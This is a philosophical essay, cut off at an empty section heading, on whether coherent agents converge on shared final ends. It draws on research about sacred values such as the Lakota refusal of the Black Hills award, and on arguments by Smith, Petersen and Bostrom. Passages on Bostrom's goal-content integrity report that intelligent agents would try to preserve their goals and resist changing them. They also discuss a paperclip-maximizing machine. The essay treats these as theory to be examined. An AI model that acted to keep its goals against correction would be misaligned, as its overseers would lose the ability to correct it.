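# What human conflicts between sacred and secular values show about whether coherent agents come to share ends

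## Sacred values, final ends and the demand for coherence

Philosophers who study practical reasoning disagree about whether an agent can reason its way to new ultimate aims. Some hold that an agent who removed every conflict among its beliefs and desires would come to want certain things, whatever it wanted at first. Others reply that a perfectly coherent agent could have any ultimate aim. Psychologists, mostly without considering this dispute, have spent several decades recording what people do when something they hold sacred conflicts with money, safety or other goods. These conflicts strain a person's values in a way that ordinary purchases do not, so the findings are a natural place to look for evidence on the philosophers' question.

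### A payment refused

The Black Hills of South Dakota are sacred to the Lakota, one of the Sioux peoples. In the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, the United States guaranteed the Sioux "undisturbed use and occupation" of a territory that included the hills, but it seized the hills within ten years. A century later the tribes won in court. According to Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, the Court of Claims put the land's 1877 value at $17.1 million, based on the gold that miners had taken from it, and added $88 million in interest. The Supreme Court upheld the award 8–1 in 1980.

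The tribes refused the money. Julie Garreau, who directs the nonprofit Cheyenne River Youth Project, explained in a statement reported by Fortune (2024) that the Black Hills were never for sale. The unclaimed award has kept growing. PBS (2011) put it at $1.3 billion, when unemployment on the Pine Ridge Reservation was above 80 percent. Teaching American History gives a later figure of more than $2 billion.

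Anyone who cares about both the hills and the people of Pine Ridge faces a conflict, and can end it in several ways. They could give up the sacred value, treat the hills like any other land, and accept the money. They could keep the value and rank the hills above any sum, accepting poverty as the consequence. They might also refuse to compare the two at all, which differs from ranking them because a ranking is already a comparison. They could redescribe the deal, calling the award back rent for a century of mining rather than a purchase price. Or they could change a belief about the facts, such as whether Congress will ever return the land.

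People have actually defended several of these. Some tribal members sued to have the fund shared out, arguing that the tribes will never get the hills back. Others have proposed using the money to buy back part of the hills, so that accepting it would help recover the land rather than complete a sale. Their opponents answer that accepting any of the money would validate the theft.

Outsiders often find it hard to tell which of these a person or a people is doing. The Native American news outlet ICT reported that the Oglala Sioux Tribe objected when CNN asked the Interior Department for the balance of the account. The tribe gave a commercial reason, that other parties would probably drive harder bargains with the tribes if the figure became widely known. An observer might have guessed instead that the Oglala found it offensive to put a price on the hills.

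### Ends, values and trade-offs

A final end is something an agent wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. People want money, by contrast, for the sake of the things they can buy with it, as the philosopher Leonard Dung notes in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*. *Superintelligence as superethical*, by the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), describes how an agent checks its instrumental ends, the ones it wants as means. The agent keeps an instrumental end if reaching it helps with the further end, and otherwise drops it and tries another. The final end is the standard for all these checks, and the puzzle is what standard an agent could use to check the final end itself. Petersen also doubts that the line between instrumental and final ends is sharp. When a council that wants a good life for its people works out what a good life consists in, it may be finding a means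 to its old end or forming a new one.

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), the psychologist Philip Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues give the standard definition of a sacred value as any value that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance", so that its members rule out comparing it or trading it with ordinary goods. A secular value is one that people accept may be priced and traded. Sacred values need not be religious. Tetlock and colleagues include the social democrat's commitment to racial equality and the radical libertarian's commitment to individual autonomy, as well as the fundamentalist's faith in God. They caution in a footnote that the definition concerns what a community professes, and that its members' actual choices may show that they do not give the value infinite weight.

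Sacred values and final ends overlap but are different. Someone can enjoy a good dinner for its own sake and still swap it for a cheaper one without regret. The same person may refuse to give up the right to vote for any amount of money, while thinking that much of its value comes from what voting achieves. A finding about sacred values applies to final ends only where the two overlap.

Trade-offs come in three kinds. A routine trade-off sets one secular value against another, as in paying a gardener. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against a secular one; Tetlock and colleagues expected most Americans to place things such as human organs, babies and the basic rights and duties of citizenship outside the market. A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, as when a tribe can recover only one of two holy sites.

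*Taboo Trade-offs* (Fiske and Tetlock, 1997) distinguishes two reasons why people balk at comparing values. Sometimes they lack practice or a common measure, which makes the comparison difficult. At other times they believe that making the comparison would itself damage one of the values, which makes the trade-off taboo rather than merely difficult. Fiske and Tetlock call this constitutive incommensurability and summarize it as "to compare is to destroy". For example, a parent who names a fair price for a child shows that they are not the right sort of parent.

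What counts as taboo varies across cultures. Fiske and Tetlock attribute this to differences in how cultures apply four basic models of social life: sharing in common, ranking by authority, matching like for like, and pricing by ratio. People find a trade-off taboo when it requires them to value something that belongs under one model in the terms of another, and Fiske and Tetlock hold that there is no higher scheme for settling conflicts between the models. The particular transaction matters too. Money can change hands over land near a sacred site without scandal when the Lakota are buying, as in 2024, when Garreau's organisation bought a tract next to Bear Butte, another Lakota sacred place.

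### Coherence and its wide scope

The word "irrational" can refer to two different failures. *Which Reasons?* (Fogal and Worsnip 2021) separates them with the case of Talia, who intends to count the blades of grass in her garden although this gives her no great pleasure, serves no worthwhile purpose and keeps her from better things. Talia falls short in substantive rationality, which means having attitudes that respond to good reasons, including wanting what is worth wanting. If she also knows that she must keep a running total to finish the count, but cannot be bothered to keep one, she falls short in structural rationality too, which means having attitudes that fit together, whatever they are about. This second failure is separate from the first because the count is pointless, so she is not ignoring any good reason to keep a total.

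Alex Worsnip, who has done much to sharpen the distinction, gives three marks of the structural kind, and Sylvan (2024) sets them out in a review of Worsnip's book *Fitting Things Together*. They are easiest to see in an example, such as a hypothetical council member at Pine Ridge who intends to build a hospital, believes that accepting the Black Hills award is the only way to pay for it, and does not intend to accept the award.

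- An observer can see the clash without knowing the council member's circumstances or evidence. Whether other funds exist makes no difference.
- Observers can agree about it while disagreeing about what is worth doing. Someone who thinks the tribes should take the money and someone who thinks they never should will both see that these attitudes do not fit.
- The fault is formal. Put any other end and any other means in place of the hospital and the award, and the pattern is still faulty.

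Much that looks like incoherence fails this test. Someone who wants both the hills and the hospital is only torn, and the tribes' refusal by itself breaks no structural requirement. In *What is (in)coherence?*, Worsnip illustrates the difference with a person who intends to be the one to tell a friend that her partner is cheating, knows that the only way to do it is to phone her today, and does not intend to call. If this person merely wished to tell the friend, not calling wouldn't be odd. But someone who sees all this clearly and feels no inclination to change anything does not really count as intending to tell her.

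Worsnip builds a general account on such cases. On this account, attitudes are incoherent when it is part of their nature that anyone who holds them all is disposed to give up at least one once fully aware of them. That disposition is an example of coherence pressure, which here means whatever pushes an agent to revise some of its attitudes when it notices that they conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) points out a difficulty for the account, which leaves little room for people who knowingly and calmly act against their own judgement of what they ought to do. It implies that either such people do not exist or their state is not structurally irrational.

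Worsnip's disposition is to give up *at least one* of the attitudes, and nothing in the account picks out which. The logical form of coherence requirements matters here. The encyclopedia's example is Ava, an environmental activist gone astray, who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. Write B for her belief that she ought to do it, I for the intention to do it, and R for "rationality requires". There are two ways to state the requirement that her intentions follow her judgement:

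- narrow scope: B → R(I)
- wide scope: R(B → I)

Given B, the narrow version yields R(I), so rationality requires Ava to intend the end of humanity. The wide version has no such obvious consequence. It rules out only having the belief without the intention, so she can comply by dropping the belief. Worsnip favours requirements of this second sort, which he calls "wide-scope in spirit" (quoted in *Fitting Things Together*, another review of the book, by Way, 2022). On this reading, the council member can meet the requirement by accepting the award, giving up on the hospital, or ceasing to believe that the award is the only source of funds. A person can always restore coherence by giving up either side of a conflict.

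Defenders of the narrow reading think the wide reading is too generous. They say that someone who forms an intention because she believes she ought to act seems to be reasoning well, while someone who drops the belief merely because she lacks the intention does not. The complaint is fair, and it describes rationalization fairly closely, as when a man takes the money first and then decides that the hills were never sacred. Defenders of the wide reading can answer that separate rules govern which attitudes a person may properly base on which, or that substantive rationality determines which of two conflicting attitudes should go. But both replies rely on something besides coherence. The man who rationalizes meets the demand for coherence just as fully as one who repents and returns the money.

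### The inference under test

Convergence here means that different agents arrive at the same final ends after ideal reflection. Petersen argues for something close to convergence and against the orthogonality thesis. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated that thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he claims that in principle almost any degree of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He takes no stand on whether an agent that was fully rational in some richer sense would have to want certain things.

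How people treat their sacred values looks like evidence against the idea that coherence leads agents to share ends. The argument has five steps and combines claims from philosophers and psychologists who were mostly not addressing one another. No single writer seems to have made the whole argument.

1. *Claims of convergence rest on what coherence pressure does to final ends.* This is a reading of philosophers such as Petersen and Michael Smith. To support it, one would have to show that their arguments run on coherence alone, with no prior view of what is worth wanting slipped in along the way. One would also have to say how much "coherence" covers. As Sylvan notes, Smith counts nonarbitrariness and systematicity among the structural demands, which is a good deal more than the absence of clashes. Evidence about agents who merely avoid clashes might not touch a claim about agents who meet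 Smith's standard.

2. *People are the best-studied agents under such pressure.* This is the bridge between the two literatures, and neither side built it. What needs showing is that people who face a taboo trade-off are responding to a conflict among their own attitudes. Tetlock and colleagues offer a different picture, in which people guard themselves and their community against moral contamination, and here the motive might be fear of blame or of losing one's place in the group. A good study would have to pull these motives apart, perhaps by comparing what people decide in private with what they decide before an audience. It would also have to check that they hold the sacred value and do not just profess it.

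3. *People often resolve these conflicts by reframing and rationalization.* Reframing is redescribing a trade-off so that it no longer seems to violate the sacred value. Rationalization is finding reasons for a choice after making it, and adjusting one's attitudes to match. This step belongs to the psychologists, but not everything they report will support it. The officials whom Fiske and Tetlock describe, who blur a trade-off, delay it or pass it to someone else, may only be hiding it from the public, with their own values unchanged. Support would have to come from measurements of people's attitudes before and after the choice, and these would have to show that a final end had moved and not merely a belief about means. There is also the question of whether the new description is true. If "back rent" is a fair name for the Black Hills award, a person who comes to see it that way has learned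 something.

4. *The results depend on the route.* This is path dependence: the outcome turns on the order in which an agent revises its attitudes, and not only on where the agent began and what the facts are. That a conflict has several possible exits does not establish this, since something about the agent might settle in advance which exit it takes. The direct test would start people off with the same attitudes and the same information, vary only the order in which they meet the considerations, and find them with different final ends afterwards. Those ends would have to last once people had seen the other order too. Both outcomes would also have to be coherent, because a group left with an unresolved clash would still be under pressure and might yet join the other.

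5. *So coherence may fix arbitrary ends.* "Arbitrary" here means that an accident of the route selected the end, and that neither good reasons nor the agent's starting point would have selected it over its rivals. The logic is simple enough. If one starting point leads to two coherent resting places, then two agents exactly alike at the outset can finish with different ends, and convergence fails. The reverse does not hold: every agent might have a single destination, and agents who began differently might still have different ones. Some philosophers have reached a related worry with no psychology at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objection that, because there is usually more than one way to repair an incoherent set of attitudes, theories that derive an agent's reasons from the repaired set leave it radically indeterminate what those reasons are. To get the same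 conclusion from human evidence, one would have to show that path dependence survives idealization. The people in the studies were short of time and information, and some of them were worried about what others would think. Convergence is a claim about agents with none of those limits.

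## The case that coherent agents would come to share ends

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that every possible agent who reasoned ideally would end up wanting some of the same things for their own sake. He has since replaced that argument with one that yields less agreement and derives it from a different source. Petersen, writing about artificial minds, relies on coherence to reach a conclusion close to Smith's original one.

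### Smith's argument of 1994

The book takes its name from three claims that look plausible individually but seem inconsistent together. Strandberg (2024) sets them out in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*. The first is that moral judgements express beliefs about objective facts. The second is that a person who judges an act to be right is motivated to do it, unless something like depression or weakness of will interferes. The third is that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire. Together, the claims seem to imply that a belief about an objective fact must bring a desire with it, although beliefs and desires are separate things.

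Smith's proposed solution was to analyse the belief. On his account, someone who believes she has a reason to keep a promise believes that she would want herself to keep it if she were fully rational. If she believes this but has no desire to keep the promise, her attitudes do not cohere. A rational person's desires will therefore tend to follow her beliefs about her reasons, without any belief having to motivate her in place of a desire.

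A lot depends on what full rationality involves. Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, lists three conditions that Smith took from Bernard Williams: the agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Williams stressed the role of imagination in deliberation, but Smith thought it far more important to check whether one's desires are "systematically justifiable" by trying to fit each one into a more general, unified and coherent set.

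In an example from Hubin that suits the theory well, two people each want their own friends to flourish but have no such wish for strangers. They look for a difference between friends and strangers that would justify the restriction, find none they are willing to defend, and both come to want everyone to flourish. They have changed their final ends rather than learned a new means to an old one.

The model for this procedure is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls devised for moral judgements. Smith (2025) describes the method in *The Ethics of Agency*. A person begins with a confident judgement about a particular case and asks which general principle supports it. She then tries the principle on other cases. When it implies a verdict she cannot accept, she revises either the principle or the verdict, keeping whichever she is more confident of, and repeats this until her views are stable.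 Rawls called this state narrow reflective equilibrium. To reach wide reflective equilibrium, she must also consider the rival principles other people hold and their reasons for them.

Rawls's method revises judgements, but Smith needed one that revises desires, so he linked the two through a further demand for coherence. In a passage that Strandberg quotes, Smith imagines two people who both believe that they would want to do a certain thing if their desires were maximally informed, coherent and unified. Only one of them wants to do it. Smith says that this person has the more coherent mind, even if the belief is false.

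If desires change with beliefs about what is desirable, then exchanging arguments about what is desirable for its own sake would lead reasoners toward the same ends. As the arguments improve and the reasoners grow more sensitive to them, they give up claims that no argument supports, and their desires change accordingly. As Smith (2024) recalls the argument in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, ideal reasoners would, at the limit, all have the same beliefs about what is desirable and the same final desires.

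Smith was hopeful about actual people too, because he thought religious thinking was losing influence and people were getting better at critical thinking. This deserves some suspicion, because many sacred values are religious. Smith counted their decline as a sign that conditions for reasoning were improving, but part of what he had to show was that good reasoning would weaken them.

His optimism also had a more theoretical basis in moral rationalism, the view that moral facts, if there are any, give everyone reasons to act, whatever they happen to want. Such facts could not guide people if even ideal reasoners were unable to discover them. So if there are such facts, ideal reasoners would know them, agree about them, and want to act on them.

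### Why agreement among actual people is not enough

Suppose that everyone who ever lives wants just one thing for its own sake, that the world contain as much pleasure as possible. After perfect reflection they would all still want it, so they would converge. Smith uses this case to explain why he needed more than that. If everyone had wanted something else at the start, they would have converged on that instead, and the moral facts would have been different. Their agreement comes from a shared starting point and owes nothing to reasoning. There are two claims to keep apart:

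- actual convergence: everyone who exists would share some final end after ideal reflection
- necessary convergence: there is some final end that every *possible* agent would have after ideal reflection, whatever it wanted at first

Smith needed the second. "Reason itself determines the content of our fully rational desires," he wrote in the 1994 book, in a line that Hubin quotes. Hubin points out that this is a demanding claim, because it requires that someone who wants other people to flourish and someone who wants them to suffer and die, each for its own sake, would end up agreeing. The claim is no easier to defend because few people, or none, want others to suffer and die for its own sake. If human beings agree after reflection, that may be because they start with similar desires, or because they are naturally inclined to reach agreement with one another. Neither would lead a very different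 kind of being to agree with us.

A defender also cannot make convergence true by definition. If wanting less suffering were part of what "rational" meant, all rational agents would want it, but the claim that they do would be empty. Hubin compares correct deliberation, as Smith has to understand it, to what Rawls called pure procedural justice, where a result is just because a fair procedure produced it and there is no separate test. A fair lottery is an example. Smith must likewise be able to describe correct deliberation without mentioning the desires it produces.

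Smith (1994) held that there are no reasons for action at all unless the desires of ideal agents converge. In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) finds inadequate support both for that requirement and for the expectation that their desires would converge.

### Shinger and Shcanlon

Smith now thinks the argument fails. To explain why, he invents two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names recall the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Each works towards reflective equilibrium, examines the other's premises, and rejects them on grounds that satisfy him. Shinger ends up with utilitarian beliefs about what is desirable and matching desires, while Shcanlon's beliefs and desires are contractualist, giving weight to whether people could justify their conduct to one another.

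Smith cannot show that either of them has made a mistake by saying that the better reasoner is the one whose premises lead to the truth about what is desirable. On his theory, what is desirable is whatever ideal reasoners would converge on wanting, so he has to identify the ideal reasoners before he can say what is desirable.

He credits the underlying objection to Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, who raised it in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). Reflective equilibrium makes a person's judgements fit together better, but her conclusions are only as credible as the judgements she started with. Smith has since made the objection more precise by distinguishing two kinds of disagreement. If two theorists share the same starting intuitions but disagree about what coherence requires, at least one of them is wrong. Theorists who agree about what coherence requires but start from different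 intuitions may both have followed Rawls's method perfectly, and both are then justified by its standard. So is someone who began with confident and appalling judgements, provided they survived the process.

Philosophers disagree about which opinions reflective equilibrium should start from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a permissive view allows any opinion, while the mainstream view admits only considered judgements. The stricter rule probably keeps out prejudices that people form in anger or haste, but it is less effective against a monstrous view that someone has held calmly for years.

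Smith anticipated some of this in 1994, when he proposed that reasoners with bad premises are guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. But Shcanlon's refusal to give way is arrogant only if Shinger is right, and otherwise it may be admirable steadiness. Smith now says that the attempt to vindicate morality in this way "is a failure". He has not shown that convergence is false, and one of his two philosophers may have made a mistake that neither can find, but the demand for coherence gives no reason to think that either has.

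Strandberg doubts an earlier step in the argument, that desires follow beliefs. The demand to have the desires one would have if they were fully coherent can conflict with the demand to have the desires one *believes* one would have. For example, a woman might wrongly believe that she would stop caring about her family's burial ground if her desires were fully coherent, and talk herself out of caring about it. Her desires would then match her belief but be further from those of her ideal self. This is a problem for ordinary people, who are often mistaken about what they would want on reflection. It matters less for ideal reasoners, since they have no false beliefs.

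### What a good agent must want

Smith's replacement argument starts from what an agent is and assumes nothing about morality. Smith adopts the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea that some kinds of thing come with a standard for being a good one. A good parasite, for instance, is good at feeding off its host, which does not make it morally good. An agent is a being that has desires, forms beliefs about how to satisfy them, and acts on both. A good agent is therefore good at learning about the world and getting what it wants. An ideal agent has these abilities to the highest degree and has them robustly, meaning it would still have and use them if things were somewhat different.

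Smith derives particular ends from robustness. An agent lasts through time, so what he does today can ruin what he does next year. He might let his abilities decay, deceive his future self, or sabotage a project he will later care about. If he avoids this only because he happens not to want to do it, his later success is not robust, because a small change in his earlier desires would have ruined it. Smith concludes that an ideal agent must want to keep his abilities and must want not to obstruct his later use of them.

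Other people can ruin his plans as well. He may be safe because their desires happen to harmonize with his, or because he is strong enough to dominate them, or because he lives out of their reach. But he would lose each of these protections if the others wanted something different, or grew stronger, or found him. According to Smith, his agency is secure only in the company of others who are themselves ideal and who all have two final desires:

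- that everyone have the abilities needed to learn about the world and satisfy their desires, which Smith shortens to a desire "that everyone be helped"
- not to interfere with anyone's use of those abilities, provided that this use does not interfere with someone else's

Ideal agents also have self-control, which they use when they are apathetic or weak-willed. In one of Smith's examples, an agent pinches himself whenever he finds that he does not most want to do what he believes he has most reason to do, and the pain makes his desires match that belief. Both desires protect "everyone", including infants and kangaroos, because Smith counts as an agent any being whose behaviour needs to be explained in terms of desires and beliefs about means.

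This lets Smith claim again that ideal agents necessarily converge, because no possible agent counts as ideal without the two desires. The convergence is much narrower than before, since he now accepts that ideal agents may differ about everything else they want. He also says he was wrong in 1994 to insist that no reasons rest on arbitrary desires. If one ideal agent held the Black Hills sacred and another did not, they could disagree about the hills forever. The desire not to interfere would presumably lead both to oppose seizing the land by force, but it would not settle whether a people who have already lost their land should accept money for it.

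Even agreement on the two shared ends leaves open how to weigh them when they conflict, as when someone could save five people by killing one. Smith has no formula for this. He says the best option is the one whose mix of helping, not interfering and living as one likes is most similar to the mix in a world where everyone is ideal, and he grants that this similarity is vague. He hopes to make it more precise by returning to reflective equilibrium and admitting only starting judgements that reflect Enlightenment values such as freedom and equality, which he thinks his argument about agency supports. Where reflection doesn't settle the weights, people will need social rules to fix them, a method he describes as arbitrary.

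Very little of this convergence comes from coherence. Smith still requires an ideal agent's desires to be general, unified and coherent, but he points out that an agent could meet all those requirements and lack both of the new desires. He objects that philosophers in the tradition of David Hume cannot criticize such an agent. In his 2025 version he also argues that the Humean view contradicts itself, because it allows an ideal agent to want anything at all while requiring a robustness that depends on having particular desires. Even if he is right, the contradiction is in a theory about agents, and a ruthless agent who had never heard of the theory could still have consistent attitudes.

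There also seems to be a gap in the new argument. An agent's safety from other people depends on their not wanting to interfere with him, and it is less clear why he must want not to interfere with them. Smith can answer that an ideal agent lives among ideal agents, who would not be secure if he were a threat to them. That follows from Smith's conception of an ideal agent, but a powerful agent might still ask why he should measure himself by it. Smith leaves for another occasion the argument that this conception is the best one available.

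### Petersen's argument from learning

Petersen argues that a superintelligence, an artificial mind far more capable than a human one, would be ethical if it were coherent, given some beliefs that any superintelligence would have. He does not think coherence is enough without those beliefs, since he grants that a coherent Caligula who wants to maximize suffering seems possible. He tries to build the case mostly from premises that Bostrom accepts.

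Petersen begins with the difficulty of stating a goal. Designers who want a machine to make as many paperclips as possible would have to decide whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether clips count if nobody could ever use them because the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into more clips. Designers cannot answer every such question in advance, even for a goal this simple, and human values are far more complicated. Bostrom agrees that a machine would have to learn any final goal of this sort.

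This again raises the question of what standard could correct a final goal. If an agent has a reason to change the goal, that reason seems to come from a deeper goal that was the final one all along, and if it has no reason, the change is not learning. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma.

His solution is specificationism, the view that some practical reasoning consists in "filling in overly abstract ends". Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, comes to value company over money. Like the council that works out what a good life is, Scrooge may have formed a new final end or found out what his old one, happiness, consists in. In his account, overall coherence guides the change. He considers this standard substantive enough to direct an agent's reasoning but too formal to count as another goal. A machine whose goal both requires and forbids clips under 20 nanometres has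 to repair that goal. A machine that learns that a certain material does not exist has to drop the goal of making clips from it.

Bostrom's favoured design for a machine that learns its goals works in roughly this way. The machine considers many utility functions, each of which gives a score to every way the world could be, and it treats the correct one as unknown. In the notation of Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, it estimates the value of a possible world *w* as

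Û(w) = Σᵢ Uᵢ(w) · P(ν(Uᵢ) | w)

Here Uᵢ(w) is the score that candidate *i* gives to *w*, P(ν(Uᵢ) | w) is the probability that candidate *i* is the correct one if the world is *w*, and ν is the "value criterion", the background test of correctness. The machine might be 3 percent confident in one candidate and 17 percent confident in another, and its working goal shifts as evidence changes these numbers. Petersen counts this as coherence reasoning, because the machine uses its beliefs to work out its goals and its goals to decide what to find out. Bostrom instead describes the machine as having a final goal of satisfying the criterion. On his description, that goal never changes, and learning "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal". If he is right, the machine cannot reason its way to ends that its designers did not in some sense give it.

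Coherence also applies over time. Bostrom holds that almost any intelligent agent will try to preserve its present goals, since its future self is more likely to achieve them if it still has them. He calls this goal-content integrity. A coherent agent therefore plans on cooperating with its later selves. But software has no clear boundary between a later self and somebody else, because a program can split, copy itself or build a descendant. Bostrom suggests that it may be better to group such beings by their shared purposes, into what he calls teleological threads, than by their bodies or memories.

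Petersen uses this to revive an old attempt to derive concern for others from concern for one's own future. The standard objection is that a person who sacrifices something for her future self is compensated later, while a person who does so for a stranger is not. This objection depends on a firm distinction between her future self and the stranger, and he thinks minds that can duplicate themselves make it obvious that no such distinction exists.

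Petersen then adds a step that he acknowledges is his own. If the machine's goals are continuous with those of its successors, they are also continuous with those of the humans who built it. A machine still working out what its goal is should therefore look at what its makers wanted. It can guess why people want paperclips, and will settle on making useful ones. If its maker was a mad scientist bent on revenge against a former boss at an office-supply store, the machine will see that she too inherited her goals from others, and that no sharp line separates her goals from other people's. These goals often conflict, so the machine will look for the most coherent arrangement of them all, as it already does with its own conflicting considerations. Petersen says that reasoning this way about every creature's goals plausibly just is reasoning ethically.

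The backward step, from an agent to its predecessors, looks weaker than the forward step to its successors. An agent wants its successors to share its goals because it wants those goals achieved. It has no matching motive to adopt its predecessors' goals. What they wanted is useful evidence if the agent's own goal is to do what they meant, or if its goal is so unsettled that it has little else to go on. A machine with a settled goal could understand exactly what its makers intended without having any motive to pursue it.

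### Bostrom's reply and the simple goal

Derek Parfit described a man who is indifferent to any pain that will come on a future Tuesday, and concluded that some final ends are irrational. If he is right, a superintelligence might be too rational to want only paperclips. Bostrom replies that such a man could have "impeccable instrumental rationality, and therefore great intelligence", while being insensitive to whatever objective reasons there may be. This reply relies on Bostrom's narrow sense of "intelligence", which does not include wanting what is worth wanting.

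Petersen answers that Bostrom's reply requires a sharp distinction between instrumental and final goals, which an agent with a complex goal lacks. He also argues that Parfit's man fails even by Bostrom's standard of goal-content integrity, because he does not preserve his goals through the week. The man schedules a painful operation for Tuesday, knowing that he will be horrified when Tuesday comes and will try to cancel it.

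The second answer works only against agents whose goals shift over time. A machine that wants paperclips every day has stable goals, and goal-content integrity gives it a reason to resist changing them. The first answer is better, but it applies only to an agent that is still finding out what it wants. So the argument depends on the superintelligence having a goal complex enough that it must learn what the goal involves.

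Petersen sees this and makes an exception. Designers might describe a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy, shape and size, and build a machine to make as many as possible. He suspects that such a simple goal might be unable to sustain real intelligence, because the wide range of means that a superintelligence uses may give its goal complex content. But he does not claim to have shown this, and says that if he is wrong we would be in serious trouble. His conclusion also depends on several plausible claims all being true. He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 percent, lower than he would have said before reading Bostrom's book.

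By 2020 Petersen had become more cautious, calling his earlier paper the best comfort he could come up with, but "pretty cold" comfort. He still describes coherence as the ultimate "umpire" between an agent's beliefs and its goals, but adds that an agent has to start with some goals because it could not seek coherence purely for its own sake. He now proposes that designers give a machine many simple rewards, such as for the sight of smiles, the sound of laughter and people's reports that they are happy, and let it work out the single complicated thing behind most of them. The designers would have to choose the right rewards in the right proportions, and might get only one try.

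### How each argument settles a conflict

An agent with many ends still needs some way of trading them off. Petersen illustrates the problem with Howard Raiffa, an expert in decision theory who had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. Raiffa and his wife really did score and weigh ten objectives. Petersen imagines three, with invented scores, and the choice turns out to depend on how one combines them:

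| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Simple total | Weights 5, 3, 2 | Weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 61 | 69 |

Petersen does not think such weights are arbitrary. People fret over these decisions because they believe one combination would be better for them, and he takes this as a sign that they are trying to get some further value right, perhaps happiness. That may be true of a choice between jobs, but it is much less clear with a sacred value, since the people who hold it may deny that it belongs in the table.

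Petersen acknowledges that how a coherence-seeking mind settles a conflict depends on its other nearby attitudes, which act as tiebreakers. Someone who wants grapes that seem out of reach can keep the desire and look for a ladder, or can lose interest in the grapes. Two agents with the same conflict could therefore settle it in opposite ways if their other attitudes differed. Petersen also worries about what he calls "thinkful wishing", in which an agent adjusts its goals to suit what it can easily get. The fox who decides that the grapes were probably sour has removed the conflict between what he wants and what he can have. To get shared and decent ends from this process, Petersen has to assume that designers supply suitable simple goals and that the machine does not resolve conflicts as the fox does.

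Smith's original argument needed people to adjust their desires to fit their beliefs. But Smith describes the requirement that connects the two as wide in scope, so it does not settle which should change when they conflict. To explain why the desire should change, he now draws on another of Thomson's ideas, that the reasons for wanting something are the considerations that show it to be desirable. On this view, the man who takes the money and then decides that the hills were never sacred has not responded to any reason. Smith's ideal reasoners never do this, because they revise their ends only in response to good arguments. He also had to assume that good arguments lead everyone to the same conclusions.

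Hubin thinks that this last assumption is almost certainly false, even for agents who start out alike. He calls a set of desires an "admissible successor" of an agent's starting desires if the agent could reach it just by correcting beliefs and deliberating as Smith describes, without any rational error. His underdetermination thesis is that at least one set of desires has more than one admissible successor. He compares the starting desires to a finite set of observations, which many different theories can fit equally well.

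Smith's replacement argument avoids that problem for the two desires it singles out, because an ideal agent has them from the start rather than acquiring them by making its other desires coherent. When the two conflict with each other or with another desire, Smith relies on a vague resemblance to an ideal world and on whatever rules a society adopts. Societies with different rules could weigh the same two desires differently, and Smith's argument would not always show that one of them was mistaken.

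## The case that coherence leaves ends arbitrary

Whether ideal agents would come to share final ends depends partly on what counts as sharing them. Sobel, replying to Smith's 1994 argument, distinguishes several meanings of "convergence". The kinds of convergence that are easiest to defend do very little to settle whether these agents would share final ends.

### Thin agreement, tastes and ideals

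Ideal agents might agree only about what each of them has reason to do. If they all accept that a person's reasons come from her own desires, they can agree that a stamp collector has a reason to attend an auction and a hermit has none, while the collector and the hermit still want different things. Followers of Hume can accept that kind of agreement. Smith needs agents to want the same things, and he compares their desires as each would state them in the first person. Two people who both want the older one to get the larger slice of cake want the same outcome, but they don't agree in Smith's sense, because only one of them wants it for herself. They would agree if each wanted the larger slice for herself, even though their desires would then conflict.

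Agreement can also be thick (specific) or thin (general). Two people may both want to listen to the Rolling Stones' *Exile on Main Street* very loud, or they may both just want to listen to music. Sobel allows that all rational agents probably agree on something very thin, such as wanting to live a good life or to avoid mistakes, but this would not bring moral agreement. Thick agreement might bring it, but Sobel would find thick agreement very surprising. He worries that a defender of convergence who has not fixed the level of generality in advance can explain away every apparent disagreement by describing the ends more generally. For instance, the Sioux and the federal government might both want a just settlement, but that leaves open whether the tribes should take the money.

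Smith has a good answer to the objection from differences of taste, which is that reflection will not make everyone prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. He treats a person's tastes as part of her circumstances, so a beer drinker and a wine drinker can agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to go to the wine bar. Sobel counts this as a virtue of the theory, but it does not cover every preference. Sobel borrows a distinction from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he liked it. Gibbard also opposes cruelty, but he wants not to be cruel even if he came to want to be. Preferences of this second sort are called ideals.

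Agents with different ideals want different things for the same circumstances. Full convergence therefore requires ideal agents to agree about which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then to have the same ideals. They would have to agree on much more than morality, because some ideals are what Gibbard calls existential, meaning choices about what kind of person to be that the chooser does not think are rationally required. Smith's ideal reasoners would have to give these ideals up or discover that they were rationally required after all.

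Sacred values resemble ideals much more than tastes. If someone who holds the Black Hills sacred imagines no longer caring about them, she will probably think she would have lost something, not that the tribes should then sell. Smith's way of handling tastes therefore does not help with conflicts between sacred and secular values.

### Building the result into the procedure

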